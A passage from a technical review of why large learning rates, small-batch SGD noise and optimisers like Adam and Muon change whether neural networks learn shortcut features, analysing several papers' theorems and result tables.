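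In this linear model, however, the overshoot has no lasting benefit. Bv returns to the balance point, and in the meantime the core weight grows more slowly because the combined pull on it is 0.06 instead of 0.095. The benefit can last only if the correction changes something that doesn't recover, such as which features a hidden unit responds to.

In a second proposition, Barsbey and colleagues split the network into a core part, a shortcut part and a remainder. They show that as the outputs grow, the gradient on the shortcut part becomes exponentially larger than the gradient on the core part. But much of this result depends on their assumption that the core part has already settled, so that minority examples produce almost no gradient on it. In the four-point model, where the core weight is still growing, a minority example's gradient on the shortcut weight is only B times as large as its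 gradient on the core weight, however large the outputs are.

### Evidence for confident errors

The main evidence is a correlation. For each learning rate, Barsbey and colleagues recorded the highest share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples at any time during training. With ResNet18, this peak share was correlated with unbiased test accuracy across learning rates on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and MNIST-CIFAR. On Colored MNIST, the peak share ranged from roughly 0.7 to 0.9 and accuracy from about 70% to 90%. Barsbey and colleagues call the correlation very strong but give no coefficient. Their supplement shows the same pattern for ResNet50 on Colored MNIST and for ResNet18 on Double MNIST.

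This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the learning rate could affect both quantities separately. The minority also dominates the loss at low learning rates. Even at the balance point of the four-point model, with no overshoot, it accounts for 75% of the loss. If the explanation is right, the benefit must come from the rise above that level, or from the larger steps the network takes once it gets there.

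Barsbey and colleagues also trained two ResNet18 networks on Colored MNIST, at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1, and classed each unit just below the last layer by whether it responded more to the digit or the colour. At the higher rate, nearly all units that favoured the digit after about the tenth step still did so at the end of training, while units that favoured the colour often switched. By the end, 55.4% of units favoured the digit at the lower rate and 85.9% at the higher rate, so the final proportions alone don't explain how rarely digit-favouring units switched.

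Barsbey and colleagues tracked how much a unit relied on colour during the first 50 steps of training a fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.1. This reliance grew until a large gradient update reduced it. They describe this as a reset, "presumably" caused by errors on minority examples. The reset is the lasting change that the linear model lacks, but they did not test whether resets would stop without the minority examples' gradients.

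### Do large steps make the margins more equal?

Puli and colleagues think a large learning rate and strong weight decay make training too unstable to maximise margins. The margins then stay closer to uniform, much as they do with the margin-control losses.

Their evidence comes from the loss curves of two CelebA runs. In the run with the larger learning rate and weight decay, the best network had similar losses on majority and minority examples and reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%. In the other run, losses were clearly higher on minority examples, and worst-group accuracy was about 20 points lower. Because the runs differed in both learning rate and weight decay, the comparison can't isolate the effect of learning rate.

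Barsbey and colleagues tested the idea on two other datasets. They divided the average loss on majority examples by the average loss on minority examples, so a ratio of 1 means equal losses.

| Dataset | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0039 | 0.0034 |
| Double MNIST | 0.0095 | 0.0000074 |

On both datasets, the losses were closer to equal at the low learning rate, the opposite of what Puli and colleagues found. The difference was small on Colored MNIST but more than a thousandfold on Double MNIST.

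These ratios are weaker evidence than they look. When a network fits its examples well, the loss at margin m is close to e⁻ᵐ, so the logarithm of the ratio is roughly the gap between the two groups' margins. On Double MNIST, this gap is about 4.7 at the low rate and 11.8 at the high rate. But the direction of the weights depends on the margins' proportions, not the gap between them. For instance, if the minority margins were 5 at the low rate and 20 at the high rate, the majority margins would be about 9.7 and 31.8, and the high-rate network's margins would be proportionally closer to each other.

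A stronger objection to the small-margin explanation is that Barsbey and colleagues continued some runs to a training loss below 0.00001 with little change in test accuracy. A typical margin at that loss is above 11, so small margins can't be necessary for the benefit. Small margins may still have contributed on CelebA, where Puli and colleagues used weight decay and selected an early network.

### Oscillation at the edge of stability

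The third explanation starts from the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ along a direction with curvature λ. With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance halves each step if the curvature is 5. If the curvature is 25, the weights jump across the minimum and land 1.5 times as far away on the other side. The distance grows like this whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, the limit from the previous section. Training close to that limit is called the edge of stability.

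Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096, using ten optimisers and learning rates from 0.0000001 to 1. At low rates, the runs behaved like gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, and followed almost the same path at different speeds. The curvature settled at a value inversely proportional to the learning rate only at high rates. Changing the learning rate within the low range therefore changes little except the training time, so an explanation that doesn't involve random batches can work only at higher rates.

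Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, connect these oscillations to unreliable features. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent and, at each step, identified the images whose loss had changed most. These often formed pairs of small groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels, such as planes and other objects, both against a blue sky. They call such pairs opposing signals because an update that lowers the loss on one group raises it on the other.

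Their account of how the sky feature loses influence runs as follows:

1. The network learns early on to predict "plane" when it detects sky, because this reduces the loss quickly.
2. Training amplifies useful signals, including sky. A small change in how the network uses sky now changes the loss a lot, so the curvature along that direction rises.
3. When the curvature passes 2/η, the steps overshoot. One step makes "plane" more likely for every image with sky, and the next makes it less likely.
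4. Whichever group an overshoot has harmed has a higher loss and a larger gradient, so the combined gradient favours using the feature less.

The last step resembles the confident-error account because examples that the shortcut gets wrong dominate the update. But here curvature causes the overshoot, which repeats in alternating directions.

To test the account, Rosenfeld and Risteski fed the ResNet-18 a plain block of sky colour during training. The network's internal response to it first grew rapidly, then slowly shrank while the predicted probabilities oscillated. They also trained a VGG-11 with a very small learning rate to approximate gradient flow. Its response matched that of ordinary gradient descent until the edge of stability, then kept growing, while the response under ordinary gradient descent slowly shrank. This is the most direct evidence that finite steps can shrink an unreliable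 feature, although they measured the size of the response, not accuracy on images where the feature misleads.

The theory is less complete. Rosenfeld and Risteski prove that curvature first falls and then rises in a two-layer linear network, but not that the oscillations that follow shrink the feature. In their model the two groups cancel exactly, so the best solution gives the feature no weight. By contrast, a background that matches the label in 95% of images remains useful until the network learns to recognise the bird. Oscillation can also bring back a feature that the network had stopped using. Rosenfeld and Risteski acknowledge that methods that reduce oscillation sometimes improve generalisation.

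Kwag and colleagues add two conditions for a group of examples to benefit from training at the edge. The group's combined gradient must align with the direction of highest curvature, and it must stay large. When they shifted images by the same distance but in random directions, so that the group's gradients no longer shared a direction, most of the benefit disappeared. The second condition explains why only the mislabelled images benefited under cross-entropy, since the gradients of the well-classified groups had shrunk.

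Minority examples could meet both conditions while a shortcut dominates, because they all push against the same feature and the network keeps getting them wrong. Once the network has memorised them, their gradients shrink and the second condition fails. Large steps would therefore have to take effect before the network memorises these examples.

### The catapult mechanism

A network can also start out beyond the edge. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied this case in a two-layer linear network with n hidden units and squared loss. In the simplest version, there is one training example with input 1 and label 0. If f is the network's output and λ is the squared length of all its weights divided by n, one step of gradient descent changes them exactly as follows:

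- f becomes (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) · f
- λ becomes λ + (ηf²/n) · (ηλ − 4)

Here λ also measures the curvature. If its starting value is λ₀, a wide network behaves in one of three ways:

- Below η = 2/λ₀, the output shrinks and the curvature barely changes.
- Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output first grows, but each step also reduces the curvature. Once the curvature is below 2/η, the output shrinks to zero.
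- Above 4/λ₀, training diverges.

Lewkowycz and colleagues call the middle case the catapult phase. With n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2, a starting output of 1 and η = 0.5, the first step takes the output almost to zero and the curvature stays near 2. With η = 1.5 instead, the output alternates in sign and reaches about −19 after five steps, and the curvature then falls sharply to about 0.12. Both runs fit the training example, but the second ends with much smaller weights.

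This provides the lasting change that the one-layer model lacked. If the steepest direction corresponds to the shortcut, as it does in the four-point model when B is large, then a catapult should shrink the weights that encode the shortcut. That last step is an inference, because Lewkowycz and colleagues didn't study shortcuts, and Barsbey and colleagues only note that their resets resemble catapults.

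Another gap concerns the loss function. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds that a catapult can also occur with logistic loss, depending on how separable the data are, but it leaves the theory for nonlinear networks open.

The catapult phase also covers a narrow range of learning rates. In networks with ReLU units, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that training diverged at about 12/λ₀, so the highest usable rate is about six times the lowest rate that produces a catapult. ResNet18's accuracy on Colored MNIST varied over a 250-fold range of learning rates. If it rose throughout that range, an initial catapult can explain only part of the rise. The edge of stability could explain more, because curvature can grow during training until even a moderate learning rate becomes unstable.

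### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations differ most clearly on the size of the network's outputs. If confident errors cause the benefit, a high learning rate should produce larger outputs before the network fits the minority examples, and capping those outputs should remove the benefit. A cap should preserve the benefit if more even margins cause it. Puli and colleagues' margin-control losses cap the outputs and still improve worst-group accuracy, so confident errors aren't the only way to reduce reliance on a shortcut. But they didn't test whether a cap removes the advantage of a high learning rate.

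Training with squared loss would distinguish the confident-error explanation from the catapult mechanism. Squared loss penalises outputs that are too large even when the class is right, so majority examples still contribute to the loss as the outputs grow. With labels of ±1, a minority share of 0.05 and outputs of size 5 in the shortcut's direction, the minority accounts for only 11% of the squared loss, compared with 98% of the cross-entropy. Proposition 1 therefore fails for squared loss, whereas Lewkowycz and colleagues derived the catapult mechanism using that loss. If large steps clearly helped under squared loss, that would favour an explanation based on oscillation.

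Lowering the learning rate partway through training can test whether large steps help only by holding the margins down. If they do, the benefit should fade once the rate drops and the margins can grow. On Colored MNIST, the advantage of a high starting rate survived such a cut, which suggests that large steps change the features early in training and that the change lasts. Catapults should occur within about the first 100 steps, so cutting the rate at that point would show how much of the benefit comes from them.

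All three explanations predict some benefit from large steps in full-batch training, but the evidence conflicts. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw an unreliable feature shrink under full-batch gradient descent, while Mirzaie and colleagues report that full-batch training does not give the same protection against shortcuts as SGD. Both results can hold if oscillation shrinks the feature too little to change many predictions. In that case, large steps would have to be combined with the noise of small batches to change more of them, and Mirzaie and colleagues consider that noise essential to the effect.

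## Does the noise from small batches push SGD away from shortcuts?

Small batches seem to push SGD away from shortcuts. In experiments by Mirzaie and colleagues, the gap in worst-group accuracy between the best and worst batch size ranged from under 2 points to about 16, depending on the dataset. They attribute the effect to an implicit penalty on gradients that comes from taking finite steps on small batches. The penalty's strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, which would also explain why high learning rates help.

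### The penalty that comes with a finite step

A step of full-batch gradient descent uses the gradient at its starting point for the whole step, although the gradient changes along the way. Gradient flow keeps adjusting to the new gradient, so it ends up somewhere slightly different. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, proved that gradient descent stays closer to gradient flow on a modified loss:

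L + (η/4) · ‖∇L‖²

Here L is the average training loss and ‖∇L‖² is the squared length of its gradient. The extra term favours paths where the loss is less steep.

For a single weight w with loss λw²/2 and ηλ = 0.1, one step multiplies w by 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies w by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified loss. In an experiment, *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same comparison with gradient flow to recover the penalty from observed updates.

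The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so weights that minimise the original loss also minimise the modified one. But a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the penalty can change which of these solutions training reaches.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to small batches. They followed SGD through one pass over the data and averaged over every order in which the batches could come. SGD computes each batch's gradient after earlier batches have moved the weights, so the average includes the influence of every batch on every other. It leaves out how a batch's gradient changes during that batch's own step. This omission acts as a penalty on each batch's gradient, and the average run follows

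L + (η/4) · (average over batches of ‖∇Lₖ‖²)

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k. Since an average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, this is the same as

L + (η/4) · ‖∇L‖² + (η/4) · (average over batches of ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖²)

The first two terms also apply to full-batch descent, but the last applies only to SGD and penalises weights at which gradients differ between batches. For random batches from a much larger dataset, the last term's expected size is η/(4b) times the variance of the gradients of single examples. Halving the batch size therefore doubles this expected size, as does doubling the learning rate.

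This effect doesn't require randomness, although people usually attribute it to noise. Smith and colleagues point out that a run that goes through its batches in a fixed order and then in reverse would follow the modified loss exactly to this level of approximation. They also tested whether variation between batches is enough without large steps, by splitting each step into n smaller ones on the same batch. This keeps the variation but divides the penalty by n. With the best learning rate for each version, a residual network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% for ordinary SGD to 88.8% for n = 16.

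In another experiment, they added the penalty directly to the loss and trained at a low learning rate, which also improved test accuracy. The best penalty strength equalled the best learning rate without the added penalty, about 0.016. These results make the penalty a credible explanation of ordinary test accuracy, but the experiments did not involve planted shortcuts.

### Why batches disagree about a shortcut

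Small batches vary a lot in their share of minority examples. If 5% of the data are minority examples, a random batch of 8 contains none about 66% of the time, one about 28% of the time, and more than one about 6% of the time. A random batch of 256 contains about 13 on average, usually between 9 and 16, and contains none only about twice in a million draws.

How much this matters depends on the classifier. The table compares two classifiers in the four-point model with cross-entropy loss, one that uses only the shortcut (u = 0, Bv = 3) and one that uses only the core feature (u = 3, v = 0). It shows how strongly a batch of 8 pushes the shortcut weight upwards in each case, in multiples of B.

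| Batch | Shortcut classifier | Core classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No minority examples | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| One minority example | −0.078 | 0.036 |

A single minority example reverses the push on the shortcut classifier's shortcut weight, because the classifier gets that example badly wrong. The same example weakens the push by only a quarter in the core classifier. The gradient variance on this weight is about 110 times as large for the shortcut classifier. Across all the training data, the shortcut classifier's pushes nearly cancel, so full-batch descent would leave its shortcut weight almost unchanged despite this variance.

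*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* had already argued that averaging can hide the information needed to tell shortcuts from mechanisms that hold everywhere. Its argument assumes that the data come from different environments, each with its own shortcuts, whereas Mirzaie and colleagues assume only chance differences between random batches.

Their general argument extends beyond linear classifiers. Under mild assumptions, for large datasets with many batches, SGD's modified loss favours solutions with a smaller gap between majority and minority gradients. A network that uses the core feature should usually have the smaller gap, but memorising the minority examples also shrinks it, because their gradients fade once the network fits them. So the penalty alone can't distinguish a network that recognises the bird from one that has memorised 240 exceptions.

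### Two theorems with opposite signs

Mirzaie and colleagues prove their most precise results for a linear classifier with exponential loss in the four-point model. Let v* be the shortcut weight in the best solution for the original loss, and let v_GD and v_SGD be the corresponding weights for the modified losses of full-batch descent and SGD. (On these data the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so a best solution exists only if something limits their size.)

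Theorem 3.1 concerns full-batch descent. If ρ is below 1/3, and B and the number of examples are large enough, then for some positive constant C

v_GD − v* ≥ C · η · √(ρ(1 − ρ)) + O(η²)

So full-batch descent relies more on the shortcut than gradient flow would, and the difference grows with the learning rate. A finite step overshoots most where the gradient changes fastest, which in this model is along the shortcut. With B = 2, ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the penalty on steepness initially speeds up the growth of the shortcut weight by 25% and the core weight by 21%.

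Theorem 3.2 gives a bound for SGD, with positive constants C₁ and C₂:

v_SGD − v* ≤ C₁ · η · √(ρ(1 − ρ)) − C₂ · (Bη/b) · √(ρ(1 − ρ)) + O(η² + 1/B)

The negative term comes from the variance between batches. When b is small enough relative to B, it outweighs the positive term, and SGD relies less on the shortcut than gradient flow would. Corollary 3.3 states the condition as an upper limit on the batch size:

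b ≤ Θ̃(B / (ρ(1 − ρ)))

The symbol Θ̃ hides constants and logarithmic factors, so nobody can calculate a safe batch size from it. But the limit does show that SGD can use larger batches and still move away from the shortcut when the shortcut is stronger or the minority is rarer. Minority examples become scarcer as ρ falls, but the shortcut also grows stronger before they stop it, which makes each of their gradients larger.

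The bound has a weakness at low learning rates because the benefit shrinks with η but the 1/B error term does not. If η is small enough, the error could exceed the benefit unless the shortcut is very strong.

### How large is the push?

The variance term has a simple form in the four-point model with exponential loss. Write p for the loss on a majority example, e^−(u + Bv), and q for the loss on a minority example, e^−(u − Bv). The term is then

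(η/4) · (ρ(1 − ρ)/b) · [(q − p)² + B²(q + p)²]

The middle factor is the variance of the minority share from batch to batch. For any fixed core weight u, the expression in square brackets is smallest when the shortcut weight v is zero, so the term always pushes v towards zero. It also pushes u up, because both losses fall as u grows.

Noise from small batches pushes SGD only weakly away from the shortcut in settings where the approximation is reliable. With B = 10, ρ = 0.05 and u fixed at 1, the shortcut's contribution to the output, Bv, settles at 1.47 under gradient flow. A learning rate of 0.01 with batches of 8 lowers this to 1.43, while the same learning rate with batches of 256 lowers it by less than 0.002. Bv is still above u, so the classifier still gets every minority example wrong. A learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 8 would lower Bv to 1.29, but this calculation is less reliable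 because steps become unstable at a learning rate of about 0.12 in this setup.

The push also fades as training continues. The penalty depends on squared gradients, so it shrinks faster than the loss, and each increase of 1 in u reduces the change in Bv to roughly 37% of its previous size. In this linear model, SGD and full-batch descent both approach the max-margin solution, which ignores the shortcut anyway. Batch noise can change how quickly they get there, but not where they are heading. (For some other optimisers, it can change the destination too, as Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, show.)

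A lasting benefit therefore requires a model that can fit the data in several very different ways, as it did for the overshoots in the previous section. Deep networks can do this, but Mirzaie and colleagues have no equally precise theorem for them.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem, SGD ends up following the shortcut. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.2, because the batches in the XOR theorem are so large and the learning rate so small that the variance penalty is negligible.

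### What happened when the batch size changed

Mirzaie and colleagues trained networks with batch sizes from 8 to 256 and a minority share of 0.05. For each batch size, they tried six learning rates and kept the highest worst-group accuracy. The table gives these accuracies in per cent, taken from an online summary of the paper.

| Batch size | Colored MNIST | Dominoes | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
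| 8 | 67.5 | 59.3 | 79.7 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 56.3 | 77.7 | 51.9 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 49.4 | 73.2 | 45.3 |
| 64 | 67.5 | 51.9 | 67.9 | 40.5 |
| 128 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 | 44.3 |
| 256 | 64.7 | 43.4 | 68.2 | 45.0 |

On every dataset, the best result came from a batch size of 8 or 16. The trend is clearest on Dominoes and Waterbirds. Reducing the batch size from 256 to 8 added 15.9 points on Dominoes and 11.5 on Waterbirds. The trend is weak on Colored MNIST. On CelebA, batch sizes of 8 and 256 differ by only 1 point, and the apparent advantage of small batches comes mostly from a single better result at 16, which is still close to chance.

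The gain on Waterbirds is useful but not decisive. The best result, 79.7%, is below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues reached by tuning standard training, and well below the 90% or more that refitting the last layer can achieve. Choosing the best of six learning rates by worst-group accuracy also requires group labels.

The table also tests the η/b rule. Tuning the learning rate for each batch size didn't remove the differences between batch sizes, as it should have if only the ratio mattered, since a batch of 256 with 32 times the learning rate would then do as well as a batch of 8. One likely reason is that training becomes unstable before large batches can reach such high learning rates. Smith and colleagues found that different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy at the same ratio only when the batch was not too large. Their formula predicts this, because for very large batches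 the variance term becomes smaller than the full-batch penalty, which doesn't depend on b.

For the two text datasets, Mirzaie and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed. The next table has one column for each batch size.

| Accuracy (%) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, worst group | 76.75 | 76.58 | 76.50 | 75.80 | 75.78 | 75.17 |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.18 | 82.40 | 81.74 | 81.93 | 80.96 | 79.34 |
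| CivilComments, worst group | 60.72 | 59.73 | 54.89 | 53.40 | 53.70 | not reported |
| CivilComments, average | 91.76 | 92.12 | 92.34 | 92.30 | 92.02 | not reported |

The results on CivilComments support the claim well. Worst-group accuracy was 7 points higher with batches of 8 than with batches of 128, while average accuracy hardly changed. The results on MultiNLI don't support it, because worst-group accuracy was only 1.6 points higher with batches of 8 than with batches of 256, while average accuracy was 2.8 points higher, so the gap between them widened. The simplest explanation is that the small-batch networks were better trained overall, because they took 32 times as many steps if all the networks made the same number of passes through the data.

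### The learning rate has a best value

Mirzaie and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate helps only up to a point. Worst-group accuracy kept rising with the learning rate after average accuracy had nearly peaked, then reached its own peak. At higher rates, training became unstable and both accuracies fell. This fits the results of Barsbey and colleagues, who excluded rates too high to train well.

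In the useful range, both settings affected worst-group accuracy more than average accuracy, and the improvement was larger on skewed datasets than on balanced ones. Mirzaie and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty acts on the shortcut itself rather than just improving the network in general. That inference is reasonable for CivilComments and Waterbirds, but MultiNLI is an exception.

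They also estimated the penalty's size in trained networks. On five datasets, networks with a smaller penalty had higher worst-group accuracy. The theory predicts this, but so does almost any other explanation, because a network that handles minority examples well, for whatever reason, has similar gradients on both groups and therefore a small penalty. A better test would add the penalty to the loss and train at a low learning rate, as Smith and colleagues did. If worst-group accuracy then rose as much as it does with small batches, the penalty would be enough to explain the gain.

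### Two workshop papers from 2025

*The Silent Helper* reports that smaller batches and higher learning rates also improve the features that deep networks learn. If so, part of the benefit should remain after the last layer is refitted. Evidence on this is limited because Kirichenko and colleagues compared batch sizes only on Waterbirds, where most of the features come from pretraining.

The paper is not independent support for Mirzaie and colleagues, because the two works have the same first author and share eight other authors, according to Mirzaie's publication list.

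*On the Potential of the Four-Point Model*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, studies how fast the classifier learns instead of which solution it eventually reaches. It finds that the four-point model can explain why the classifier learns the core feature faster with small batches. Studying speed may be the more useful way to apply the model, because its long-run solution ignores the shortcut at any batch size, and real training stops before reaching that solution.

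### Small-step theory and large-step gains

The main problem with this explanation is that the theory assumes small steps, but the gains appear at large ones. Smith and colleagues' derivation requires the learning rate times the number of batches in one pass through the data to be small, an assumption they call "an extreme approximation". With 50,000 images, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, that product is 50.

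The formula may still give the right direction of the effect well outside the range where its proof holds. In Smith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the product was about 24 at the best learning rate, yet adding the penalty to the loss still reproduced most of the benefit. Barrett and Dherin likewise argue from their experiments that the range where their formula works overlaps substantially with ordinary learning rates.

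It can't do so near instability, however. In the single-weight example, if ηλ is 1.5 instead of 0.1, one step multiplies w by −0.5, so w jumps across the minimum. Gradient flow on the modified loss multiplies w by about 0.07 and never crosses, because a smooth downhill path in one dimension has to stop at the minimum. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their series does not converge near instability and therefore misses oscillations. They leave open whether oscillations contribute to SGD's advantage.

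The theory of how SGD's noise affects training is unsettled even for simpler problems. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues remark in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning* that SGD's supposed regularising effect lacked a precise explanation for convex quadratic losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum.

Direct evidence also shows that small batches aren't always enough to prevent shortcuts. Shah and colleagues' search included batches of 4, and the selected networks still used only the simple feature. Noise can't push a network towards a core feature that it has barely begun to learn.

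### Would full-batch training at a high learning rate do as well?

Mirzaie and colleagues' view that the benefit is unique to SGD conflicts less than it seems to with explanations that need no batch noise, because they apply to different step sizes. Theorem 3.1 covers steps small enough for the modified loss to be a good approximation, and oscillation begins only when steps are too large for that. Full-batch descent could therefore rely more on the shortcut as the learning rate first rises, then less once the steps begin to overshoot.

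The batch-size results above can't show whether small-batch noise pushes SGD away from shortcuts, because they stop at a batch size of 256, about a twentieth of the Waterbirds training set. An experiment that would decide the question is to compare small-batch SGD with full-batch training on the same network and shortcut data, with full-batch learning rates up to the point where training diverges. Every run should continue until it reaches the same training loss. Full-batch training takes far fewer steps per pass through the data, so it would otherwise look worse just because it hadn't finished.

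If full-batch training at high learning rates reached the worst-group accuracy of small-batch SGD, batch noise would be unnecessary. If accuracy stayed flat or fell as the rate rose, even past the edge of stability, the noise would be essential. An intermediate result is plausible, because large steps clearly change full-batch training. MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich, reports that its researchers found the learning rate influences which kind of solution gradient descent reaches. But they studied the size of the weights and the sharpness of the loss, and a solution that is flatter or has smaller weights may rely on a shortcut just as much.

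## Does the choice of optimiser change which feature wins?

Changing the optimiser can change which feature a network relies on, but no optimiser protects against shortcuts in general. Adam and Muon, two widely used alternatives to SGD, more quickly learn features that SGD would learn slowly. This helps when the slow feature is the core feature and hurts when it is the shortcut. The size of the effect is uncertain because the main comparison of Adam and SGD on shortcut data did not tune SGD's learning rate on most of its tasks.

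### What each optimiser equalises

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average r of the squared gradient. Leaving out some small corrections, it then updates the weight w as follows:

w ← w − η · m/√r

If the averages cover only the current step, m/√r is the gradient divided by its absolute value, so it equals +1 or −1. Every weight then moves by exactly η, and the gradient's sign determines only the direction. Much of the theory of Adam is about this simplified version, called sign descent.

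Muon instead treats the weights between two layers as a matrix. Any gradient matrix G is a sum of perpendicular directions, each with its own strength, or singular value. In symbols, G = USVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and S holds the strengths. Muon drops S:

W ← W − η · UVᵀ

This gives every direction in the update the same strength. In practice, Muon applies the rule to a running average of gradients and computes UVᵀ only approximately. The exact version without averaging is called spectral descent.

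In the four-point model, the shortcut's contribution to the output grows B²(1 − 2ρ) times as fast as the core feature's at the first step of SGD. Sign descent, which represents Adam's equalising here, moves both weights by the same amount, so the ratio is B. The table gives both ratios for a minority share of 0.05.

| Shortcut scale B | SGD | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2 |
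| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.5 |

Sign descent shrinks the head start of a strong shortcut, but it also more than doubles the relative speed of a weak one. (Muon moves in the same direction as SGD here, because the weights form a single row and the gradient has only one direction.)

### A straight boundary and a bent one

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest theoretical case for Adam. Its data have two informative coordinates. The negative class forms one cluster on the left, and the positive class forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary uses both coordinates to bend around the negative cluster.

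They train a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights on unlimited data. Under gradient descent with very small steps, every hidden unit ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, so the network ignores the second coordinate and its boundary is a straight line (Theorem 1). Under sign descent, the units with positive output weights end up pointing diagonally, half of them upwards and half downwards in a wide network, and the boundary bends (Theorem 2).

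The difference comes from how far each method steps when a gradient is small. A unit that initially points slightly upwards responds a little more to the upper positive cluster than to the lower one, so the clusters' vertical pulls nearly cancel, leaving a small upward gradient. Gradient descent takes a small vertical step, and the larger horizontal steps soon dominate the unit's direction. Sign descent takes a vertical step as large as the horizontal one.

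In Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments in this setting, Adam's bent boundary was only slightly more accurate than gradient descent's boundary, by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points on test data. With batches of 50 examples, Adam's boundary was still more bent than SGD's, but less so than with full batches.

The theorem also doesn't include a shortcut that misleads at test time, so using both coordinates can only help. Its proof uses a linear loss, which gives an example the same weight in the gradient however well the network classifies it. In the XOR model, the core feature is delayed because examples lose weight as the network classifies them better, and that can't occur under a linear loss.

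### Adam and SGD on shortcut data

Vasudeva and colleagues then compared the two optimisers on data with shortcuts. In one task, they trained a two-layer network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. The zeros had a small red patch in the corner, while the ones and twos had a green patch. When they swapped the patch colours at test time, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. The SGD network's predictions also matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

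The residual networks were trained from random weights on the Dominoes images of cars and trucks. The table gives their worst-group accuracy in per cent, before and after last-layer retraining.

| Network and minority share | SGD | Adam | SGD, refitted | Adam, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 0.05 | 0.8 | 14.2 | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-18, 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 60.4 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-34, 0.05 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 59.3 | 82.7 |
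| ResNet-34, 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.6 | 69.1 |

Adam did not make these networks resist the shortcut. Even the best Adam network misclassified about 86% of its worst group. But after refitting, the Adam networks' accuracies were 11 to 23 points higher than SGD's in every row, which suggests that they had learned more about cars and trucks, even though their predictions mostly followed the digit.

On the four standard benchmarks, where the networks started from pretrained weights, the worst-group accuracies (with standard deviations over four runs) were:

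| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

The differences on the two image datasets are well within the variation between runs. The differences on the text datasets are large, but on CivilComments Adam's average accuracy was also 10.7 points higher, so the SGD network may have been poorly trained. MultiNLI is better evidence for Adam, since worst-group accuracy was 12.8 points higher with Adam and average accuracy only 1.6 points higher.

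### Were the learning rates tuned?

Vasudeva and colleagues ran a small search for each optimiser, but varied the learning rate only for Adam. They tried two rates for Adam on each of the four benchmarks and kept the setting with the best worst-group validation accuracy. For SGD they used one rate per dataset, taking the rates for the image datasets from Liu and colleagues' *Just Train Twice* and using 0.001 for the text datasets.

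For the patch and Dominoes experiments, they list only one learning rate per optimiser. On Dominoes, SGD's rate was 0.001, the lowest in Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments on Colored MNIST. On the ten-class version of Dominoes, Barsbey and colleagues raised a ResNet18's unbiased accuracy by 21 points by changing only the learning rate. A 13-point gap between optimisers at one rate each could therefore be partly or entirely due to the learning rate.

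The fairest test is the one on artificial bit data, where Vasudeva and colleagues tried several learning rates for each optimiser and kept the best. The core feature was a staircase function of eight bits, the shortcut was a single bit, and the minority share was 0.1. They refitted the last layer to predict the core feature and measured how well its output correlated with that feature, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They repeated the comparison with four ways of drawing the initial weights:

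| Initial weights | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Normal, scale 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Normal, scale 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Normal, scale 1 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Adam did better in every row, so its advantage isn't only due to tuning. But the paper's main comparison uses the last row, where the gap is by far the largest. With the other initial weights, the gap is between 0.08 and 0.14, which is less than the variation in SGD's results across the four rows. With initial weights at scale 1, both optimisers learned the shortcut early. The Adam networks then lost most of it as they learned the core feature, while the SGD networks kept it.

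### When learning one thing at a time helps

*To Use or not to Use Muon* presents the opposite case, in which SGD's simplicity bias protects against a shortcut. Its theory begins with a two-layer linear network, where each singular direction of the input-output relation acts as a feature with strength s.

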